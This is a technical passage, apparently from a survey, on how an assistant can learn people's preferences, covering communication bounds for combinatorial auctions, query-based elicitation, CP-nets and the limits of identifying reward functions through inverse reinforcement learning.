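- If Ana has $v$ and Ben has $\tilde w$, the total value is $v(S) - w(S) + w(M)$, so $S^*$ must make $v - w$ as large as possible.
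- If Ana has $w$ and Ben has $\tilde v$, the total value is $w(S) - v(S) + v(M)$, so $S^*$ must make $v - w$ as small as possible.

The difference $v - w$ is therefore the same for every bundle. It is zero for the empty bundle, so $v$ and $w$ are identical, which contradicts the assumption. Every valuation therefore requires its own messages.

A valuation consists of $2^L - 1$ numbers, and Nisan and Segal show that the message space must have at least $2^L - 1$ dimensions. (Their definition of dimension rules out packing many numbers into the digits of one.) This bound is tight for two people, because Ana could send Ben all $2^L - 1$ of her values and he could then work out the best split himself.

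### Settling for a good split

The problem remains even if a slightly worse split is acceptable. Suppose every bundle is worth either 0 or 1 to each person. Bundles with fewer than half the items are worth 0, those with more than half are worth 1, and those with exactly half may be worth either. There are $\binom{L}{L/2}$ bundles with exactly half the items, so there are $2^{\binom{L}{L/2}}$ possible valuations. The dual of each valuation is also one of these valuations, so finding the best split takes at least $\binom{L}{L/2}$ bits. The best total is at most 2 and any worse split loses at least 1, so a method that guarantees more than half of the maximum must find the best split exactly.

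For 40 items, this comes to about 138 billion bits, which Nisan and Segal calculate would take 164 years of continuous typing. Giving everything to whichever person values the full set more requires only two numbers and guarantees half of the maximum. With $N$ people, the same rule guarantees $1/N$, and improving on it takes at least $\ln 2 \cdot e^{L/(2N^2) - 2\ln N}$ bits. This is exponential in $L$ as long as there are far fewer people than items. Nisan and Segal also construct probability distributions for which doing better than $1/N$ even on average takes exponential communication, though they do not claim that these distributions are realistic.

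Values are *submodular* if each item adds less the more items one already has. This rules out complements, but finding the exact best split remains exponential. The dual argument doesn't apply directly, because the dual of a submodular valuation is usually not submodular. Nisan and Segal instead construct values for which only even splits can be best. Each item adds $2/L$ until the bundle is one short of half the items. The next item adds between $1/L$ and $2/L$, depending on the exact bundle, so the values can contain an exponential amount of information. Finding the best split takes at least $\binom{L}{L/2} - 1$ numbers, and guaranteeing more than $1 - 1/(2L)$ of the maximum takes at least that many bits. For 40 items, this second bound applies only to guarantees above 98.75% of the maximum. Giving each item in turn to whoever gains most from it guarantees half of the maximum with only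 $NL$ numbers.

The table shows how much polynomial communication can guarantee when the number of bidders may be large. The first four rows restate the bounds that *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025) lists as the state of the field. The last row comes from Nisan and Segal.

| Type of values | Meaning | Share of the maximum |
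|---|---|---|
| General | Extra items never hurt | Order $1/\sqrt{L}$ |
| Subadditive | Two bundles are never worth more together than separately | 50% |
| XOS | The highest total on any of several lists of item values | 63% |
| Submodular | Each item adds less the more one has | Between 63% and 82%; exact figure unknown |
| Gross substitutes | A higher price for one item never makes the person drop another | As close to 100% as desired |

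Qiu and colleagues' own results concern *single-minded* bidders, who each want only one particular bundle. Each can describe that bundle in one short message, yet adding these bidders makes the problem harder. In the limit of many other bidders, they lower the best guarantee from 63% to 50% for XOS values and from 50% to a third for subadditive ones. In the XOS construction, the items form a grid. Each XOS bidder wants items from one row, and each single-minded bidder wants a complete column. To satisfy nearly everyone, the auctioneer has to find a small set of columns that suits all the XOS bidders and leave the other columns whole for the single-minded ones. Each XOS bidder accepts exponentially many sets of columns, so finding a common one takes exponential communication.

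### Restrictions that make the questions affordable

Elicitation takes few queries when a small set of numbers can describe the values or the supporting prices. If only pairs of items interact, Ana's value for a bundle is the sum of its item values plus an adjustment for each pair. Asking for the value of every single item and every pair is enough to calculate all these numbers. For 30 items, that takes 465 value queries, compared with about a billion to ask about every bundle.

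With gross substitutes, Ana's valuation may be complicated, but one price per item is enough to support the best allocation. Nisan and Segal describe how to find these $L$ prices by linear programming. The assistant proposes prices and a target gain for each person, then asks whether any bundle would give anyone more than their target. Each such bundle rules out some of the possible prices and targets, and the number of rounds is polynomial. *Strong substitutes* are a related class, and *Learning Strong Substitutes Demand via Queries* (2020) uses demand queries to learn such preferences as a list of bids.

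Other methods come from *exact learning*, the study of how to identify an unknown function by asking questions. Its *membership queries* ask for the function's value at one point, just as value queries do. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete guess, and the answer is either "yes" or an example on which the guess is wrong. A person could hardly check a billion values, but Lahaie and Parkes (2004), in *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation*, show how a demand query can do the same job:

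1. The assistant guesses each person's valuation and computes the best allocation and supporting prices for those guesses. The prices apply to whole bundles.
2. It asks each person whether their bundle is the best one for them at those prices.
3. If everyone says yes, the allocation is optimal, even if the guesses are wrong about other bundles.
4. If someone prefers another bundle, the guess must be wrong about at least one of the two. Value queries for both show which, and the assistant corrects its guess.

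Suppose Ana's wishes are a list of $t$ packages, and a bundle is worth as much as the best package it contains. When the assistant finds a bundle that it has undervalued, it removes items one at a time, putting an item back only if removing it lowers the value. The remaining items form a package from her list. Learning the whole list takes $t + 1$ equivalence queries and at most $tL$ membership queries.

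The prices on bundles are essential here. Blum and colleagues prove this with a grid of items, say 20 by 20. Ana would be happy with any complete row and Ben with any complete column, but every row crosses every column, so they cannot both have one. We then toss a coin for each item and suppose that Ana would also be happy with all the "heads" and Ben with all the "tails". Only this split satisfies both. A value query to Ana is informative only if the bundle lacks at least one item from every row. She says yes to such a bundle only if all the missing items are tails, and the probability of that is at most $2^{-20}$. Finding the split therefore takes about half a million value queries on average, although each person's list has only 21 packages. The number of queries still grows exponentially if we add demand queries with a price per item. With prices on bundles, Lahaie and Parkes's method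 needs a few dozen proposals and at most about 8,400 value queries per person.

These guarantees are consistent with Nisan and Segal's theorem because the number of queries depends on the length of the description, which can be exponential. If the values of 30 items simply add up, a list of packages needs over a billion entries, while a polynomial needs only 30 terms. If any single item is enough to satisfy Ana, the list needs 30 entries and the polynomial over a billion terms. The assistant does not always need to know in advance which description will be short. Santi et al. (2004) prove in *Towards a Characterization of Polynomial Preference Elicitation with Value Queries* that if two classes of valuations are each easy to elicit with value queries, so is their union.

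Sometimes the assistant can find the best split without learning much about anyone's values. Suppose Ana accepts any bundle of at least a certain size, except for one secret bundle of exactly that size, and Ben's wishes have the same form. Blum and colleagues show that learning one such valuation for 30 items can take 145 million value queries, but finding the best split takes at most nine. The assistant finds Ana's minimum size by binary search, then asks a few more questions to find two bundles of that size that she accepts. It then asks Ben whether he would accept the items left over from the first bundle. If not, it gives Ana the second bundle and Ben the rest. Ben has at most one secret exception, so if he rejects the leftovers from both bundles, no split could have satisfied both people.

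### Conditional preference networks

A *conditional preference network*, or CP-net, which Craig Boutilier and colleagues introduced in 1999, describes preferences that depend on context. For example, Ana may prefer a hotel to a cabin when she goes to the coast but a cabin to a hotel when she goes to the mountains, with everything else equal. The network has an arrow from destination to lodging and a table with one row for each destination, giving her lodging preference there.

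Suppose a holiday has 20 features with two options each, and each feature depends on at most two others. The tables then have at most 80 rows in total. If the assistant knows which features depend on which, it can fill in each row by asking Ana to compare two holidays that differ only in that row's feature. Without any such structure, ranking all $2^{20}$ holidays would take at least 19 million comparisons.

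Finding Ana's favourite takes only 20 questions, provided the dependencies are not circular. The assistant starts with the features that depend on nothing else, then asks about each remaining feature after settling the ones it depends on. It can skip every row for a context she has already rejected.

A CP-net often leaves two holidays unranked, because it may not show whether a better destination makes up for a worse hotel. Even when the network implies a ranking, working it out can be NP-hard. These limits matter when Ana's favourite is sold out and the assistant has to compare the holidays that remain. A CP-net also doesn't record how much a person values each option, so the assistant could not use it to divide vouchers between Ana and Ben for the highest total value.

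### Elicitation in experiments

Worst-case bounds don't show how many questions a typical auction needs. Hudson and Sandholm (2002), in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, measured this number on simulated bidders because no real data were available. They assigned values to each bidder's bundles in random order. Each value was drawn uniformly from the range that, given the values already drawn, kept every bundle worth at least as much as any smaller bundle inside it. Each result is an average over ten sets of bidders.

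Their program used the same rule to draw conclusions from the answers. Ana's value for a bundle is a lower bound on her value for every bundle that contains it and an upper bound on her value for every bundle inside it. The program discarded any allocation that it could prove was no better than another. It then asked a value query about a randomly chosen bundle that someone might still receive.

With two bidders and ten items, the program needed 361 value queries on average, under 18% of the 2,046 possible ones. The share fell as the number of items grew. Choosing questions at random from all bundles barely reduced the number of queries, and an older, seemingly cleverer rule required either half of the possible questions or all of them, depending on how it broke ties. Letting bidders compare bundles as well reduced the average from 361 value queries to the equivalent of 324, if a comparison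 counts as a tenth of a value query.

Nisan and Segal's bound for two bidders and ten items is 1,023 numbers, almost three times what Hudson and Sandholm's program needed on average. The bound comes from cases in which every split is equally good, and random values rarely come close to that. But the number of questions can still grow with the number of items, even if the program asks a smaller share of the possible ones. For two bidders and 30 items, even 1% of the possible value queries would be 21 million.

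Later systems ask a fixed number of questions and accept that the allocation may not be the best. *Efficient Preference Elicitation in Iterative Combinatorial Auctions with Many Participants* (Maruo and Kashima, 2024) builds on a design that first asks each bidder to value some random bundles and trains a neural network on each bidder's answers. The system then computes the allocation with the highest predicted value, asks the bidders to value the bundles they would receive, and trains the networks again. When the questions run out, it chooses the best allocation among the bundles that bidders have valued. Maruo and Kashima also train the networks to resemble one another, so that one bidder's answers help to predict another's values.

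In simulated spectrum auctions, the method found better allocations than the earlier design, both with 196 items and more than 30 bidders and with 98 or 196 items and 50 similar bidders. Even 98 items form about $3 \times 10^{29}$ bundles, so the networks can succeed only if the bidders' values follow patterns that can be learned from a small sample. The method has no guarantee for bidders whose values lack such patterns.

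### From auctions to one person's wishes

Nisan and Segal's bound does not apply when Ana is the only party. If she knows her own values and all the options, she can name her favourite among the $2^{30}$ bundles of 30 items in 30 bits. The dual argument requires a second party whose private information is as rich as hers. Qiu and colleagues note that if only one bidder is XOS and the others' valuations have short descriptions, that bidder can find the best allocation herself once the others have stated theirs.

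Even with one person, a rich utility function is enough to make the number of value queries very large. If only one group of 15 activities out of 30 would delight Ana, finding it can take about 155 million value queries, for the same reason as with the 1,024 packages. Predicting all her choices takes many questions, no matter what kind the assistant asks. If each of the 155 million groups may be acceptable or not, independently of the others, the assistant needs 155 million yes-or-no answers to learn which ones are.

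The communication bound does apply to one person if the assistant has complicated information of its own. Blum and colleagues point out that the second bidder in an auction can stand for a marketplace with discounts and package deals. Suppose the assistant knows the cost $c(S)$ of every bundle, Ana knows her value $v(S)$, and they want the bundle with the highest $v(S) - c(S)$. This is the same problem as splitting the items between Ana and someone whose valuation is the dual of $c$. If every activity has a fixed price, the assistant can show Ana 30 prices and let her choose. If the cost can be different for every combination, finding the exact best bundle requires communicating $2^{30} - 1$ numbers in the worst case, even though only Ana has preferences.

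A demand query saves the assistant many questions, but Ana also has to be able to work out the answer herself. Hudson and Sandholm note that determining the value of even one bundle can be computationally intractable for a bidder. If Ana wants a large group of activities that don't clash, finding her favourite bundle means solving the clique problem.

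## What behaviour cannot reveal about a reward, even with unlimited data

The assistant could use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer Ana's reward function from her behaviour rather than from her answers to questions. In the standard form of the problem, set out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), the learner knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount rate, and observes the agent's policy.

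Even if the assistant has watched Ana long enough to know exactly how often she takes each action in each state, it cannot single out her reward function. If the reward is zero for every step, every policy has a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including Ana's. Excluding this trivial answer doesn't help much. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the example of an agent that moves from place A to place B, which may be because it likes B or because it dislikes A.

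Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this ambiguity is tolerable if the goal is only to imitate someone, but not if the goal is to learn what they prefer.

The amount of ambiguity depends on how Ana's behaviour follows from her reward. The simplest model is that she always takes an optimal action. In the *Boltzmann* model she sometimes makes mistakes, but seldom costly ones:

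$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q(s,a'))}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if she takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. A larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. The *maximum-entropy* model uses the same formula with a different $Q$, because it assumes Ana also values variety in her actions and plans for it. The results below assume the learner knows which model is right.

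### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour the same

*Potential shaping*, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose Ana can spend each day in the mountains (A) or at the coast (B). She gets a reward of 1 whenever a step ends at B, and the discount rate is 0.9. The table shows this reward and two shaped versions of it, both with a potential of 0 at A.

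| Step | Original reward | Potential of 10 at B | Potential of −10 at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 1 | 10 | −8 |
| B to B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 | 10 |

Ana's best policy is to go to the coast and stay under all three rewards, even though they seem to describe different people. With the original reward, she enjoys every day at the coast. With a potential of 10, she loves arriving and hates leaving, but is indifferent to the days in between. With a potential of −10, she dislikes the journey there and is delighted to leave.

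The added terms cancel because each step adds the discounted potential of the state it leads to, and the next step subtracts it. Over a whole trajectory, only the potential of the starting state is left, so $G' = G - \Phi(s_0)$. Ana cannot change where she starts, so the returns of all her options change by the same amount. If she is at the coast, for example, a one-day detour to the mountains lowers her return by exactly 1 under each of the three rewards.

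*Rescaling* multiplies the whole reward by a positive constant. This never changes which policy is best, but it can change how often Ana makes mistakes. In the example, the better action beats the other by 1, so with $\beta = 1$ a Boltzmann traveller chooses it 73% of the time. If the rewards double, she chooses it 88% of the time. The assistant can therefore learn the scale if it knows $\beta$, but not otherwise, because doubling the rewards and halving $\beta$ gives the same behaviour.

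*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that adding a constant to every step's reward can change behaviour unless the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. If Ana can end her holiday whenever she likes, an extra reward of 1 per day gives her a reason to stay longer.

*Redistribution over next states* changes the rewards for the different results of an action but keeps their average the same:

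$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau(s,a)}[R'(s,a,s')] = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau(s,a)}[R(s,a,s')].$$

Suppose a mystery tour is equally likely to go to a lake or a castle. Ana might value each at 1, or she might value the lake at 2 and the castle at 0. The tour is worth 1 on average in both cases, so she books it equally often. If the operator starts going to the lake only one time in ten, the tour is still worth 1 to her in the first case but only 0.2 in the second.

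### How much each kind of data settles

Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which changes to a reward cannot be detected from each kind of data. The table gives their main results for unlimited data from one environment. The data in every row also cannot determine the rewards for steps that can never happen.

| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy, including every action that ties for best | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
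| Boltzmann or maximum-entropy policy, with known $\beta$ | Shaping and redistribution |
| Choices between gambles over whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and rescaling |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states |
| Noisy comparisons of any parts of trajectories | None |

An optimal policy settles the least. Formally, a new reward $R'$ keeps the same actions optimal if there is some function $\Psi$ of the state such that

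$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau(s,a)}[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action was already optimal. In the coast example, $\Psi$ can be zero everywhere. Any reward then fits if it gives 0 for steps that end at the coast and a negative number for the others. A day in the mountains might cost Ana 0.01 or a million, and she would avoid it either way.

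Noisy behaviour reveals more, just as noisy answers did, because the frequency of a mistake shows how much it costs. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe what is left for a maximum-entropy agent when the reward depends only on the state and the action. For any function $v$ of the state, the reward

$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau(s,a)}[v(s')]$$

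produces exactly the policy $\pi$, and no other rewards do. If $v$ is zero everywhere, Ana simply likes the actions she takes often. Other choices of $v$ explain the same actions by where they lead.

Counting unknowns gives the same result. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 rewards to find. The policy provides only three independent numbers per state, or 300 in total, because the four action probabilities add up to 1. That leaves 100 free numbers, one for each state.

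Recent papers confirm that better data of the same kind would not help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that shaping cannot be detected, however rich the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general sets of states and actions, including continuous ones, and adds that rewards in situations the agent never reaches also remain undetermined. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses an extra condition to pick one reward from all those that fit, but the result is Ana's own reward only if hers meets that condition.

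Comparisons can reveal preferences that behaviour doesn't. Ana's bookings don't show whether she prefers the lake to the castle, but the assistant can find out by asking her to compare a tour that went to one with a tour that went to the other.

The last row of the table requires very flexible comparisons, such as between a single step and no step at all. If Ana prefers the step 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies that its reward is 1. As with her weights for warmth and quiet, this inference works only if the noise has exactly the assumed form. If she makes no errors, her comparisons reveal only the order of the trajectories, which may not be enough to choose well among gambles, as with the standby fare.

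### When the ambiguity does harm

If the assistant only needs to act optimally for Ana in the environment where it watched her, the ambiguity is mostly harmless. Every reward that fits her Boltzmann policy has the same optimal policies as her true reward, because neither shaping nor redistribution changes them.

A main reason to learn a reward is to use it in new environments, where behaviour may change. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model fitted to old behaviour may not predict the new behaviour. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tax on financial trades. Predicting the tax's effect requires knowing what investors want from trading as well as how they trade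 now.

Skalse and colleagues prove that redistribution can make a learned reward useless after even a small change in the transition probabilities. Suppose the mystery tour now goes to the lake 60% of the time. The assistant has learned only that the two rewards average 1, so they could be 496 for the lake and −494 for the castle, which would make the tour worth $0.6 \times 496 - 0.4 \times 494 = 100$. They could also be −504 and 506, which would make it worth −100. The tour could have any other value too, and so could every other action whose probabilities have changed.

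A learner with a preference for small rewards would never pick such extreme numbers. But its estimate for the new tour would come from that preference, and Ana's behaviour would provide no evidence that the estimate is right.

This result requires rewards that depend on the next state. If they depend only on the current state and the action, redistribution is impossible, but shaping can still cause errors. Suppose Ana gets a reward of 1 for each day she starts at the coast. Shaping with a potential of 10 there moves the reward to the journey, so taking the ferry from the mountains earns 9 and staying at the coast earns 0. The shaped reward fits her behaviour perfectly. But if the ferry stops sailing, an assistant that relies on this reward will keep sending her to board it, because each attempt still earns 9.

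Potential shaping in its original form, with a reward that depends on the next state, avoids this error. Ana then receives the bonus for reaching the coast only if she gets there, and the shaping doesn't change the optimal policy, whatever the transition probabilities are. This invariance still depends on the discount rate.

### Watching more than one person or environment

Suppose Ben has the same reward function as Ana but is less patient, with a discount rate of 0.5. Under the original reward, he should go to the coast and stay. Under the reward modified by a potential of −10 at the coast, staying there forever is worth $2/(1-0.5) = 4$ to him, while leaving at once and never returning is worth 10. So if the assistant sees that Ben also usually stays at the coast, it can reject the modified reward.

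If Ana and Ben are both noisy in the Boltzmann or maximum-entropy sense, watching both of them removes all the ambiguity in this example except for an added constant. Any reward that fits Ana's behaviour differs from the true one by $0.9\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for some potential $\Phi$, and any reward that fits Ben's differs by $0.5\,\Psi(s') - \Psi(s)$ for some potential $\Psi$. If one reward fits both, the two expressions must be equal for all four steps between A and B. Comparing steps that start in different places but end in the same one shows that $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ have the same gap between A and B. Comparing steps that start in the same place but end in different ones shows that 0.9 times this gap equals 0.5 times the gap. The gap must then be zero, so both potentials are constant.

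Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two maximum-entropy agents with the same reward but sufficiently different discount rates or transition probabilities determines the reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues give an easily computed test for whether the agents differ enough. Let $T_a^i$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. Placing $I - \gamma_1 T_a^1$ and $I - \gamma_2 T_a^2$ side by side for each action, then stacking the results for all actions, gives one large matrix. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank $2|\mathcal{S}| - 1$.

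Rolland and colleagues tested the condition on 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and five actions, and it held for every pair. It also held in a grid of 100 squares where an agent's moves sometimes went astray. They could recover the reward there by changing either how often moves went astray or only the discount rate.

Two situations can pass this test and still be too similar to recover the reward accurately in practice. If Ana's discount rate is 0.90 and Ben's is 0.91, the argument above requires dividing by the difference of 0.01, so a small error in their estimated behaviour can grow about a hundredfold.

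One person can be enough if her holiday has a fixed end. Suppose Ana starts in the mountains, makes one choice on each of two days, and gets no reward afterwards. Her choices on the last day depend only on immediate rewards, so they show how much better one action is than the other in each place. Her choice on the first day also depends on where she will be the next day, so it shows how much better it is to start the last day at the coast than in the mountains. Together, these differences determine all her rewards up to a constant. Cao and colleagues give exact conditions for this, which require the reward to be the same each day and the learner to know the value of each final state.

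The ambiguity is worse when rewards may change from day to day. Shehab and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an explanation of the behaviour with the fewest possible changes. It starts at the last day and works backwards, keeping each reward for as long as that reward can explain the behaviour. If Ana's tastes changed more often than that minimum, the algorithm's answer will be wrong.

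If the reward depends only on the current state and not on the action, a single maximum-entropy agent can be enough to identify it, provided the agent's actions affect the next state in sufficiently varied ways. Rolland and colleagues note that this is the same condition under which two discount rates are enough.

Some ambiguity remains however many people the assistant watches. The weather, for example, changes from day to day regardless of what anyone does. Ana may love or hate sunny days, but if the weather changes her enjoyment of every option by the same amount, it doesn't affect her choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that with any such outside variable, no number of experts is enough to determine the reward up to a constant, even if the weather follows different patterns in different places.

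### Good decisions without the true reward

The assistant doesn't need to know how Ana feels about the weather as long as neither of them can influence it. Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for when this kind of incomplete knowledge is enough. Observing experts in two environments is enough to act optimally in a third exactly when observing an expert in the third would not narrow down the reward any further. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of work in economics and machine learning, also reports that a reward can transfer without being fully identified if the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent.

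In one experiment, Rolland and colleagues used a grid with 400 states in which a random wind pushed the agent. Data from four experts, each with a different wind pattern, did not identify the reward, and adding more experts gave no further information about it. But an agent trained on the recovered reward acted optimally in a wind pattern that none of the experts had faced.

Another test used a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The matrix had rank 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward, but data from two levels of volatility were still enough to predict investment at a third. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, existing capital and new investment) made it possible to recover the reward exactly.

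*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) takes a similar approach to games in which one player responds to another. Observing one fixed pair of policies can leave the responding player's reward ambiguous, so the goal is to find any reward that leads to approximately the same best responses.

### People who discount the future inconsistently

All these results assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) cites extensive evidence that people are better described by hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+kt)$, where $k$ is a constant.

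Skalse and Abate give the example of a gym membership with $k = 1$. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the results 30 and going home 0. Before buying, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$, so it seems worthwhile. After buying, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so going home seems better. They distinguish three ways to deal with this conflict. A *resolute* agent sticks to the original plan and exercises. A *naïve* agent buys the membership and then goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees this and never buys it.

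Even if the assistant knows that Ana is naïve with Boltzmann noise, it can't tell whether she would benefit from help getting to the gym. Her behaviour also fits a different reward, with 1 for buying the membership, −1 for exercising and 0 for everything else. Under both rewards, the membership looks better than going home by 1 before she buys it, and exercising looks worse by 1 afterwards, so every action has the same probability.

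But suppose the assistant plans for Ana using consistent, exponential discounting with a discount factor of 0.9. Under the original reward, buying the membership and exercising is worth $-1 - 0.9 \times 16 + 0.81 \times 30 = 8.9$, so she should exercise. Under the alternative reward, exercising only lowers her total, so she should buy the membership and go home.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the person and the planner give different relative weights to the next step, some reward other than the true one fits the person's behaviour equally well but has different optimal policies for the planner. This problem arises for any true reward, for all three kinds of agent, and in nearly any environment where every episode ends after a limited number of steps. The assistant would need other evidence, such as Ana's answer when asked whether she values the results of exercise.

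### Choosing among the rewards that remain

When no further evidence is available, a common approach is to pick any reward that fits and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option whose worst possible loss is smallest. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the feasible reward set and $L(r,x)$ the loss from choosing $x$ if the true reward is $r$. The learner then chooses

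$$x^* \in \arg\min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} L(r,x).$$

The worst-case loss of $x^*$ also measures how much the learner could lose because of the missing information. If this loss is too high, the learner should collect more evidence before acting.

They illustrate this with a simulated person who drives along a road and places different values on a ball, a square and a triangle. The learner has to estimate how much better it is for her to keep right than left. The true difference is 0.39. After one demonstration and five comparisons, the rewards that still fit the data give differences ranging from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which is wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary reward from the set could be wrong by 1.64. Because the range includes both positive and negative values, the learner can't be sure which side she prefers.

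Their algorithm for this kind of estimate runs in polynomial time. But finding the most cautious policy for a new environment is generally computationally hard, and caution about every possible reward can lead to poor decisions under the likely ones. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) therefore average over the rewards that fit the observed behaviour.

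The average depends on how much weight each reward gets. Giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any data. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose a range of rewards that gives every policy equal weight in the observed environment. For an optimal expert that always takes the same action in a given state, the average in each visited state is then, up to rescaling, 1 for the action the expert took and 0 for every other action. For a maximum-entropy expert that can reach every state, it is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$.

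In simulations, an expert moved around a grid, and the learner then had to act in a copy of the grid where each arrow action moved it in the opposite direction. The learner tended to repeat the expert's actions as far as possible. This works well if the expert liked the actions themselves, but if the expert was trying to reach a particular square, the same actions now lead away from it.

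## How many demonstrations inverse reinforcement learning needs

No number of demonstrations can single out Ana's reward function, so researchers set the learner a goal it can reach. The learner might look for one useful reward under which the observed policy is optimal, or it might estimate the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that makes that policy optimal.

### Finding one reward that fits

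A reward of zero everywhere fits any policy, so the learner has to find a more informative reward. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) studies rewards that depend only on the state. It assumes that the learner knows the expert's policy and estimates the transition probabilities from samples.

Let $F_{ia}$ list how many more discounted visits the expert makes to each state by taking her usual action in state $i$ instead of action $a$. Her policy is optimal for a reward $R$ exactly when $F_{ia}^\top R \ge 0$ for every state and every alternative action. A problem has margin $\beta$ if some reward whose absolute values add up to 1 satisfies $F_{ia}^\top R \ge \beta$ in every case. If the learner estimates every $F_{ia}$ to within $\beta/2$, it can find a nonzero reward for which the expert's policy is optimal. With $n$ states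 and $k$ actions, Komanduru and Honorio show that order $\frac{n^2}{\beta^2}\log(nk)$ samples are enough, apart from a factor of $1/\alpha$ in their full formula. Every state must have a chance of at least $\alpha$ of being the first one reached from the start, so $\alpha$ cannot exceed $1/n$ and this factor is at least $n$. If the best possible margin is zero, the slightest estimation error can make a correct reward seem wrong, and no finite number of samples is enough.

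Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that some problems need order $n\log n$ observed steps. They construct $n$ problems that look almost alike but require different rewards. The learner needs order $\log n$ bits to identify which problem it faces, and each step provides only order $1/n$ bits.

These two bounds are far apart. In simulations with seven states, seven actions and $\beta \approx 0.0032$, a version of the lower bound that takes $\beta$ into account gives about 370 steps, while the upper bound for 95% confidence is over a billion. All five methods that Komanduru and Honorio tested failed more than half the time near the lower bound and improved only well above it.

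### Estimating every reward that fits

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set the more ambitious goal of estimating the whole feasible set. They consider episodes of $H$ steps (the *horizon*), with $S$ states, $A$ actions and no discounting. Rewards lie between −1 and 1 and may change from step to step. A reward is feasible exactly when it has the form

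$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p_h(s,a)}[V_{h+1}(s')] - C_h(s,a),$$

where $h$ is the step and $p_h$ gives the transition probabilities. $V$ can be any function of the state and the step that is zero after the last step, and its two terms amount to potential shaping. $C_h(s,a)$ is the cost of choosing action $a$. It can be any nonnegative number for actions the expert never takes, but it must be zero for those she does. The learner therefore needs to know only where each action leads and which actions the expert takes.

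The *Hausdorff distance* measures the error between the true set $\mathcal{R}$ and the estimated set $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$:

$$D(\mathcal{R}, \hat{\mathcal{R}}) = \max\left\{\sup_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\,\inf_{\hat r \in \hat{\mathcal{R}}} \|r - \hat r\|_\infty,\;\; \sup_{\hat r \in \hat{\mathcal{R}}}\,\inf_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \|r - \hat r\|_\infty\right\}.$$

Here $\|r - \hat r\|_\infty$ is the largest difference between the two rewards over all states, actions and steps. If $D$ is at most 0.1, every feasible reward is within 0.1 of some reward in the estimated set, and every estimated reward is within 0.1 of some feasible reward. $D$ therefore penalises a learner both for missing rewards that fit and for including rewards that don't. The PAC requirement is that $D \le \varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

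An error of $\varepsilon$ in each reward can add up over an episode. Metelli and colleagues show that planning with the counterpart of the true reward loses at most $2H\varepsilon$. For $H = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the loss is at most 4, where returns range from −20 to 20.

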